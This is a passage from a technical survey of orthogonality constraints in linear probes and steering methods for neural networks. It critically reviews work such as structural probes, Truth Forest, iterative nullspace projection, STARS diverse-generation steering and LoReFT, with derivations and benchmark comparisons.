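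The experimenter should also compare the subspaces that different seeds find. For two solutions X and Y, ‖XᵀY‖²/k is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for random ones. With k = 2048 in 4096 dimensions, random subspaces score about 0.5, so agreement is much easier to detect with a small k.

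## Probes constrained to be orthogonal

A probe can pick up information that the network itself never uses. Researchers build sets of perpendicular probes in three main ways:

- They learn one rotation for several tasks and let each task weight the rotated axes differently.
- They train several classifiers for one concept and penalize overlap between the weight vectors.
- They train a probe, project its direction out of the activations, and train the next probe on what remains.

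The usual aim is to stop probes from duplicating each other, but perpendicular weight vectors do not guarantee this.

### One rotation for several tasks

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) learns a matrix B such that, for word vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² approximates the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) write B as its singular value decomposition UDVᵀ. U preserves lengths, so it cancels and the distance becomes ‖DVᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². The probe then consists of a rotation Vᵀ and one scale per axis, and several tasks can share the rotation while keeping their own scales.

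They trained these probes on BERT-large (d = 1024), using a quadratic penalty with weight 0.05 to keep V orthogonal. The probes predicted the distances between words and the depth of each word in parse trees, in a hierarchy of word meanings and in the order of the sentence. They also trained probes on randomly generated trees to test for memorization. The table gives some of the rank correlations at each task's best layer. Selectivity is the average correlation over all the real tasks minus the average over the random ones.

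| Task | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Orthogonal probe, all tasks together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parse tree, depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Parse tree, distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Word meaning, depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Word meaning, distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Random tree, depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Random tree, distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
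| Selectivity | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

For a single task, the first two columns compare probes that can express the same functions. Each probe's predictions depend only on the symmetric matrix M = BᵀB = VD²Vᵀ, which has 524,800 free entries in either form. The penalty does not bias the result here either, because an exactly orthogonal V can produce every possible M. Limisiewicz and Mareček say that the orthogonal form gives up the convexity of the original loss, but that loss is convex only in M, not in B. In one dimension, for example, |1 − b²| has a peak at b = 0 between two minima.

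The gain in selectivity must therefore come from training, which probably favoured solutions of lower rank. Most entries of D converged to zero, and 19 of the 1,024 axes were enough to predict depth in the word-meaning hierarchy. Adam can shrink an axis's scale by changing one entry of D, whereas removing a direction from B takes coordinated changes to many entries. Adding an absolute-value penalty on D cut the correlation from 0.128 to 0.037 for random depths, but only from 0.858 to 0.856 for parse depths. An ordinary structural probe with a penalty on its rank might be just as selective, but Limisiewicz and Mareček do not report that comparison.

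Sharing V between tasks restricts the functions the probes can represent, because every task's M must then have the same eigenvectors. In layer 16, parse distance used 126 axes and word-meaning distance used 131, with none in common, although randomly chosen sets of those sizes would share about 16. This separation suggests that BERT stores the two kinds of information in perpendicular subspaces, but the small loss of accuracy from joint training is better evidence that the subspaces were already close to perpendicular. A shared rotation cannot represent subspaces that meet at 60°, so training has to make them either overlap or separate completely.

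### Several probes for truthfulness

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, trained groups of orthogonal probes to distinguish true from false answers, using the outputs of individual attention heads. They trained the probes in each group one after another with L-BFGS. Each probe's loss included the absolute values of its inner products with the earlier probes, multiplied by 0.05. They then combined each group into one vector and added it to the head's output to make the model more truthful.

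In LLaMA-7B, the method raised a combined score for true and informative answers from 29.6 to 50.2. Most of the gain came from Random Peek, a sampling technique that cuts each training answer at a random position before recording the activations. Perpendicular directions alone raised the score to 36.7. Random Peek alone raised it to 49.7, and adding perpendicular directions raised it by only another 0.5 points.

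Even the rise to 36.7 overstates the benefit of using several directions. An earlier method that steers along a single probe's weights scored 34.1 in the same experiments, so the additional directions seem to account for only about 2.6 points. The combination rule limits their contribution by giving the k-th direction a weight of e⁻ᵏ. With three perpendicular unit vectors, the combined direction is only 21° from the first probe.

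Chen and colleagues got their highest score, 63.2, by combining Random Peek with directions taken directly from the training samples instead of orthogonal probes. That version also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more. *Truth Forest* therefore gives little evidence that orthogonal probes improve steering.

### Removing each direction before training the next

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) enforces orthogonality without a penalty. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it to remove a property such as gender from word embeddings:

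1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector w.
2. Replace every embedding h with its projection perpendicular to w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.

A classifier that starts from zero and takes ordinary gradient steps on the projected data learns a weight vector w perpendicular to the earlier directions. If P is the projector that removes those directions, the loss depends on w only through wᵀPh, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors Ph, which are all perpendicular to the removed directions. A random start can leave a component along a removed direction, and Adam can introduce one by rescaling each entry separately. Projecting w with P before using it removes any such component.

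Multiplying many projectors together also accumulates rounding error. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by adding up the projectors onto the classifiers' directions and computing the nullspace of the sum.

After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, based on the class means, protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds and disturbed the rest of the embedding space less.

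### Why the number of probes is not a dimension

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with an example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of S, and let the activation be (S + N, N). The best least-squares probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S. Projecting out this direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This component still correlates with S, so a second probe succeeds, and the count is two.

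If the activation were (S, N) instead, the count would be one. The two versions differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. In both, the class means differ only in the first coordinate, so setting that coordinate to zero removes the label completely. INLP needs a second round in the first version because it removes the probe's weight vector instead of the difference between the class means.

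In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a series of probes, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, until performance fell to chance. They counted about 20 directions for whether a video was physically possible and 40 to 50 for the direction of motion, rising to 80 near the output. They took this as evidence of a distributed, high-dimensional representation. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used a similar procedure but estimated that only two or three directions dominate the physics subspace.

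Jin and colleagues tested how much the choice of coordinates matters in V-JEPA 2, one of the models Joseph and colleagues had studied. They removed ten directions that predicted whether a hand was touching an object, then trained a new probe. When they did the removal in the original coordinates, the new probe's AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.665. It was 0.776 when they stretched the space unevenly before the removal, with the greatest stretch ten times the smallest, and undid the stretch afterwards.

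They also ran the video study's stopping rule on simulated four-dimensional data, using Adam and probes with two outputs. Two such probes should cover all four dimensions, but the rule accepted an average of 5.75, with a cap of eight. The later probes therefore overlapped with earlier ones, probably because their weights kept components along directions already removed.

This criticism does not affect evidence from steering in the original coordinates, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. When Joseph and colleagues edited the activations along all their probe directions at one layer, the decoded direction of motion came within 0.5° of the target. Editing along a single direction left an error of over 80°.

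### Perpendicular weights and correlated outputs

The outputs of two perpendicular probes can be almost identical. Suppose two activation coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular, but both outputs depend mostly on the first coordinate, and their correlation is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. An optimizer can therefore satisfy the orthogonality constraint by changing the weights in directions where the activations barely vary.

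Language model activations have many such directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in an 8192-dimensional space. They compared truthfulness probes using a covariance-weighted cosine,

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. For mean-zero data, this is the correlation between the two probes' outputs. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models and concepts. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% in every condition, and the ordinary one as little as 6%. The relationship was weaker when the reference probe was a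 difference of class means.

To make the outputs of k probes uncorrelated, the constraint should be

XᵀΣX = I

which also gives each output a variance of 1. If Σ is invertible, setting Y = Σ^(1/2)X turns this into YᵀY = I, the ordinary constraint. Since xᵀh = yᵀΣ^(−1/2)h, the researcher can whiten the activations, train Y with any of the methods described so far, and recover X = Σ^(−1/2)Y. In whitened coordinates, the two probes in the example are only 11° apart.

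Using the covariance also resolves the problem with INLP's count. The covariance-weighted version of the projection step replaces a centred activation h with

h − Σw(wᵀh)/(wᵀΣw)

For two classes, a least-squares probe has w proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. Substituting this w gives LEACE's formula, so one step is enough. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that the count no longer depends on the coordinates if the inner product, the probe and its regularization all transform consistently. They add that covariance is only one such choice and not necessarily the right measure of meaning.

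Whitening can amplify noise. In the example, a probe whose output is uncorrelated with that of (1, 1) must have weights proportional to (1, −100), so its output depends almost entirely on the low-variance coordinate. With fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance is not invertible. Raising its small eigenvalues stabilizes the calculation, but the result then depends on the coordinates again. A simple alternative is to keep only the leading principal components before whitening.

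The right constraint depends on the purpose of the probes. If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, adding a multiple of x₁ to an activation leaves the second probe's output unchanged, which is useful for editing. Uncorrelated outputs are more useful when several probes should provide separate evidence about one concept. They should not be required for concepts that occur together, such as beards and neckties, because accurate probes for those concepts should have correlated outputs.

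Park and colleagues (2024) propose a different non-Euclidean inner product, called the causal inner product. They design it so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular vectors. They estimate it from the vectors a language model assigns to its output vocabulary.

### Penalty, projection or joint optimization

The three ways of enforcing orthogonality can give different probes even in two dimensions. Suppose the best unconstrained probes point at 0° and 60°. Sequential projection keeps the first and moves the second to 90°, which is 30° from its optimum. Reversing the order moves the other probe instead. Joint optimization on the Stiefel manifold can split the adjustment, putting the probes at −15° and 75° if both are weighted equally. With equal weights, a joint quadratic penalty also splits the adjustment evenly, but it leaves the probes slightly less than 90° apart.

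| | Joint penalty | Sequential projection | Joint Stiefel optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the order of the probes matter? | No | Yes | No |
| Are the final vectors perpendicular? | Approximately | Yes, if each weight vector is projected before use | Yes, with a retraction |
| What needs tuning besides the probe itself? | Penalty weight | Stopping rule | Learning rate |

**Penalties** are the easiest to add to existing code, and they allow a different weight for each pair of probes. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used one in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* to separate concept directions in image classifiers. In celebrity photographs, the directions overlapped for attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties. They added α‖CCᵀ − I‖² to the loss, with the concept vectors as the rows of C, and continued training for 300 epochs. The vectors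 became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well. Some of this may be the easily achieved orthogonality described above, which makes little difference to the outputs. Too large an α would produce arbitrary perpendicular directions, so they suggest tracking AUROC and stopping if it falls too far.

**Sequential projection** suits problems with a natural order. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues first extracted five directions that predicted truthfulness across all their datasets, then directions shared by some of them, and finally four for each individual dataset. The dataset-specific directions performed near chance on other datasets, partly because earlier steps had already removed most of the shared information. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) considers two orders for removing bias from several languages. Starting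 with all languages together may capture patterns that are weak in any one of them, while starting with individual languages may preserve more of what is specific to each.

Joint optimization is the natural choice for a few probes when none has priority over the others. A good starting point is the polar factor of the matrix formed by the unconstrained weight vectors, each scaled to unit length. None of these studies trained the same probes in all three ways, so the advantage of joint optimization over a well-tuned penalty is unknown.

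The accuracy of the same probes without the constraint is an essential baseline for any method. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for types of harmful content averaged about 90% accuracy on ordinary hidden states and 87% on orthogonalized ones. A much larger drop would suggest that the concepts share directions that the constraint separates. If accuracy hardly changes, the correlation between the probes' outputs shows whether the probes have become less redundant or differ only in directions along which the activations barely vary.

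## Orthogonal steering directions and low-rank edits

Steering methods use orthogonal directions to make generations run in parallel diverge, to define the subspace that a learned edit can change, and to keep multiple added vectors from overlapping. A good result in one of these uses is only weak evidence for the others.

### One steering vector for each parallel run

A language model that answers the same prompt 20 times often gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, try to prevent this with STARS, which needs no training. At every token, STARS collects the activations of N parallel runs at one layer as the columns of a d×N matrix H. It then adds the columns of V, one steering vector per run, chosen to solve

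max over V of log det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = αI

The square root of this determinant is the volume of the parallelepiped that the steered activations span. The volume is large when the activations are long and point in different directions. The constraint makes the steering vectors perpendicular and gives each one length √α, so V is a point on the Stiefel manifold scaled by √α.

The iterative solver starts from N vectors perpendicular to every column of H, which guarantees a nonzero volume. It then minimizes the negative log-determinant by Riemannian gradient descent, with a polar retraction and a backtracking line search. The Euclidean gradient is −2(H + V)[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)]⁻¹, and the inverse always exists because the line search accepts only steps that increase the volume. Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest squared gradient norm over K steps falls as O(1/K), the usual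 rate for Riemannian descent. But 100 iterations took 1.2 to 4.3 seconds, and STARS requires a new V for every token.

They therefore replace the descent with one step from the same starting point V₀. The step direction is H itself, which is tangent there because V₀ᵀH = 0. A quadratic approximation of the loss gives the step size. With σᵢ the singular values of H and pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + α), it is

η = Σᵢ pᵢ / (2 Σᵢ pᵢ²)

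The polar retraction then restores the constraint. This step cut the gap to the iterative solver's final objective from about 7% to about 2%, in about 3% of the running time.

### STARS has an exact solution

The best steering matrix is √α times the polar factor of H, so neither the descent nor the approximation is needed. Adding a matrix whose singular values all equal √α can raise each singular value σᵢ of H by at most √α, so the volume cannot exceed ∏ᵢ(σᵢ + √α). If H = UΣWᵀ is the thin SVD, then the polar factor is UWᵀ, and V = √α·UWᵀ satisfies the constraint and reaches this bound because H + V = U(Σ + √α·I)Wᵀ.

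The one-step method moves towards this solution but stops before reaching it. As η grows, the retracted point approaches √α·UWᵀ and the volume keeps rising. The quadratic approximation wrongly implies that the volume peaks at a finite η. For two runs with singular values 3 and 1, and α = 1, the volume is 3 without steering, 4.47 at the starting point, 6.90 after the single step and 8 at the exact solution.

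The exact solution should also take less computation. Finding V₀ as described requires a full SVD, which takes on the order of d²N operations, while the exact solution needs only a thin SVD, which takes on the order of dN². For 20 runs in 2048 dimensions, the thin SVD takes about 100 times fewer operations. The larger volume may not produce better text, however.

The formula also implies that when 20 runs have barely diverged, so that their activations are nearly identical, only about 5% of the squared length of each optimal STARS steering vector lies along their common direction. The rest amplifies the differences between runs, however small or meaningless.

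The steering vectors can also be very long. Zhu and colleagues set α to C times the square of H's largest singular value, with C = 0.1 or 0.5. For 20 nearly identical activations and C = 0.5, each vector is about 3.2 times as long as the activation it changes.

### Test coverage and ideas

In the first benchmark, TestEval, a model writes 20 tests for a program, and the score measures how many of the program's lines the tests execute. The table gives results in percent at sampling temperature 1.0, with C = 0.5. "Random" adds random vectors, and "from mean" pushes each run away from the average activation.

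| Model and steering | Valid syntax | Runs without error | Lines covered, one test | Lines covered, all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, none | 89.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, random | 90.0 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, from mean | 90.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, STARS | 79.8 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, none | 18.1 | 11.9 | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, random | 22.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
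| Qwen3 1.7B, from mean | 83.1 | 58.1 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, STARS | 72.2 | 41.9 | 82.2 | 91.1 |

STARS greatly increased coverage in both models, but most of the gain appears with one test. Only 1% of unsteered Gemma's tests ran, so its one-test score of 5.3% must refer to a test chosen from those that ran. STARS mainly increased the number of programs with at least one working test. Diversity may well have helped, since 20 nearly identical tests tend to fail together. Combining tests that cover different lines added only 1 point for Gemma and 9 for Qwen.

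Gemma's syntactic correctness fell 10 points at this temperature and 17 at temperature 0.2. Qwen's rose 54 points, but pushing its runs away from the mean raised it by 65, so the improvement did not depend on perpendicular vectors.

Random vectors in a space this large are already nearly perpendicular, yet they helped Gemma very little. So perpendicularity alone doesn't explain the result, and the directions must also suit the current activations. Zhu and colleagues do not report a version that maximizes the volume without the orthogonality constraint. Removing the constraint would not simply make all the steering vectors equal, because the determinant is already larger when the activations point in different directions.

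The intervention point also matters. STARS edits the outputs of attention heads before the model multiplies them by an output matrix. Angles at that point depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as they do for queries and keys. In Gemma's residual stream, where an orthogonality constraint is easier to justify, C = 0.1 gave 33.5% line coverage, nearly as much as the main configuration, with much less damage to syntax (87.7% valid). With C = 0.5, almost none of the outputs ran.

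On LiveIdeaBench, models proposed four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1 mini scored them from 0 to 10. STARS raised Qwen2.5 3B's fluency score, which measures how different the ideas are, from 2.68 to 5.09 at temperature 0.2, but only from 5.42 to 5.81 at temperature 1.0.

The main results for both benchmarks come from a single random seed. In a repetition with three seeds, run only for Qwen2.5 3B on LiveIdeaBench, steering at temperature 0.2 again raised fluency, from 2.60 to 5.08, but lowered originality from 5.83 to 5.56. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without steering gave a fluency of 5.27 and an originality of 6.01, both higher than with steering at 0.2.

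The time per question rose by 0.1 to 2 seconds. The increase was 2–11% for three of the four combinations of model and task, but for Qwen2.5 3B the time rose from 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.

### LoReFT and DiReFT express the same edits

LoReFT learns an edit from training examples instead of computing one at each token. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, derived it from distributed alignment search by replacing the value taken from another input with a learned one:

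h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is an r×d matrix with orthonormal rows, W is an unconstrained r×d matrix, and b is a vector of r numbers. The edit replaces the coordinates of h in the subspace spanned by R's rows with Wh + b. The language model's weights stay fixed.

DiReFT drops both the constraint and the subtraction:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

The two formulas describe exactly the same set of edits. Any LoReFT edit becomes a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. In the other direction, take a QR factorization W₂ᵀ = QT, where Q is d×r with orthonormal columns and T is r×r and upper triangular. Then set

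R = Qᵀ, W = TW₁ + Qᵀ, and use Tb as the new offset

Substituting these into the LoReFT formula gives h + Q(TW₁h + Qᵀh + Tb − Qᵀh), which simplifies to h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). If W₂ has full rank, Q and T are unique up to signs. If not, some columns of Q are arbitrary, but the identity still holds.

A difference in score between LoReFT and DiReFT must therefore come from training. In the original 2024 experiments, LoReFT averaged 0.9 to 1.2 points higher than DiReFT on commonsense reasoning across four LLaMA models. For LLaMA 7B, the averages were 80.2 for LoReFT, 79.0 for DiReFT and 74.7 for LoRA, which trained about 27 times as many parameters. On arithmetic, LoReFT scored 42.6, DiReFT 40.6 and LoRA 46.9.

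An ablation on the arithmetic tasks separates the effect of the orthogonality constraint from the effects of the other changes. All variants except DiReFT used LoReFT's training settings, and the numbers are averages over three seeds.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h), no constraint | 42.4 | 49.0 |
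| DiReFT, own settings | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The methods in the last four rows can all express the same edits. Removing the orthonormality constraint at LoReFT's settings lowered the score by 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger, both within one standard deviation. DiReFT's larger drop may come from its separately tuned settings, which edited 8 layers instead of all of them. Expressive power mattered much more than orthonormality here. The method in the first row, which adds the same vector to every hidden state it edits, scored far worse than the methods whose edits depend on the input.

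The constraint does not limit the size of the edit either. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies LoReFT to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a set of linked papers. It adapts a trained classifier to shifted data by editing the nodes with the least certain predictions, and it requires orthonormal rows in R to prevent "excessive deviation" from the pretrained representations. But W and b are unconstrained, so the edit can be as large as it could be without the constraint on R. A penalty on the edit's length would limit the deviation directly.

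Their method was more accurate than five alternatives on all five datasets. On arxiv, the largest, its accuracy was 69.6%, against 66.7% for the best alternative. None of the alternatives uses LoReFT, so the comparison gives no evidence about the effect of the orthogonality constraint. Their main ablations vary the training loss and the choice of nodes.

### Training a single vector well

Training also makes a large difference for steering vectors. AxBench tests whether steering can bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers while keeping them relevant and fluent, and scores the result from 0 to 2. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-4 LoReFT as a baseline, which scored 0.701 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.777 on Gemma 2 9B. The paper's own method, which adds a single vector at a few prompt tokens, scored 0.758 and 0.859 on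 the same models when trained with an ordinary language-modelling loss, and 0.803 and 0.905 with a preference loss.

LoReFT can add any fixed vector at the tokens it edits, because setting W = R reduces its formula to h + Rᵀb. If both methods edit the same tokens, LoReFT's lower score must therefore come from training or overfitting, which is a real risk with 72 examples per concept. The comparison is not controlled, because Bao and colleagues took LoReFT's scores from the original AxBench study instead of retraining it.

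Their results for a vector added at every token support the same point more strongly. They write the vector as αv, where α is a learned scale and v is an unconstrained direction. Fixing α at 1 still allows every possible vector, since v can have any length. Yet on the smaller model, training with α fixed scored 0.072, while training α and v jointly scored 0.736.

One recommendation for a model of width d is to scale α's initial value and learning rate in proportion to √d, and those of v in proportion to 1/√d. Similarly, for orthogonal steering vectors, the learning rate on the Stiefel manifold controls how fast the directions turn, so the strengths αⱼ need a separate learning rate suited to the size of the activations.

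### Adding several steering vectors

STARS adds only one of the perpendicular vectors in each run, so it provides no evidence about adding several to the same activation, as a user might do to make text both more formal and more cheerful.

If x₁ and x₂ have length one and cosine ρ, adding α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ changes the component along x₁ by α₁ + α₂ρ. If the vectors are perpendicular, ρ is zero and the component along each vector changes by exactly its intended strength. Orthogonality also limits the total size of the edit, and larger edits are more likely to damage the text. Eight perpendicular vectors of length 5 sum to a vector of length 14.1, but if every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the sum has length 30.

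Orthogonal steering vectors can still affect the same behaviour. Suppose x₁ is a steering vector for formality, x₂ is one for another attribute, and g₁ is the gradient of a formality score with respect to the hidden state. A small edit α₂x₂ changes formality by about α₂g₁ᵀx₂, so keeping formality fixed requires x₂ to be perpendicular to g₁, which may point in a different direction from x₁. For example, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if g₁ = (1, 0.5), the edit still changes formality by about 0.5α₂. The gradient also varies between inputs, so there may be no fixed x₂ that avoids this side effect on all of them.

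Later layers can also make the vectors interact, because many models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before each layer's computations. Suppose h has length 10, and we add two vectors of length 5 that are perpendicular to h and to each other. After rescaling to length one, the component along the first vector is 0.447 with that vector alone and 0.408 with both, a 9% reduction. If the two vectors had a cosine of 0.5, the component would rise to 0.567 with both, so orthogonality reduces the interference here but does not remove it.

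For a general behaviour score f and edits a and b, the interaction is

f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

For small edits a and b, the effect on f of adding both differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately aᵀKb, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of f. This term is zero when a and b are orthogonal with respect to K, which is different from ordinary orthogonality. For example, if f is the product of two coordinates, adding either of the orthogonal edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the origin leaves f at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

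LoReFT edits can interact even when they write to perpendicular subspaces. If the second edit follows the first, it computes W₂h after the first has changed h, where W₂ now denotes the second edit's W. The value it writes then shifts by W₂R₁ᵀ times the first edit's change, expressed in that edit's basis R₁. For the edits to be independent, W₂R₁ᵀ must also be 0, or both edits must be computed from the original hidden state. *ReFT* raises the question of whether learned orthogonal subspaces can work together without further training, and describes its initial findings as encouraging.

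Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more independent concepts than dimensions. Eight steering vectors in 4096 dimensions can still be perpendicular to one another, but this overlap means they cannot all be perpendicular to every other concept in the model.

Their theory also predicts that the same vector will work on some inputs and fail on others. For each input, they consider the difference between its representation and one that would express the target concept. Two steering vectors at the same angle to this difference can deviate from it in different directions, so one may strengthen the concept while the other suppresses it. Different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference, so knowing the difference is not enough to tell which deviations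 help. Gao and colleagues report consistent evidence across 100 concepts and several models. A vector's average effect can therefore hide opposite effects on individual inputs.

Making overlapping vectors perpendicular can also weaken them. Vectors for formality and politeness may overlap because polite text is often more formal, and removing the shared part could make both less effective. In *Truth Forest*, which targeted a single behaviour, extra perpendicular directions helped only slightly.

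To test the orthogonality constraint directly, researchers could train steering vectors for formality, sentiment and sentence length with and without it, then steer with each vector alone and with every combination. Scoring all three attributes each time would show the side effects of single vectors and the interactions between them. The comparison should match the norm of the combined edit as well as the individual strengths, since otherwise an apparent benefit of orthogonality might only reflect a smaller edit.
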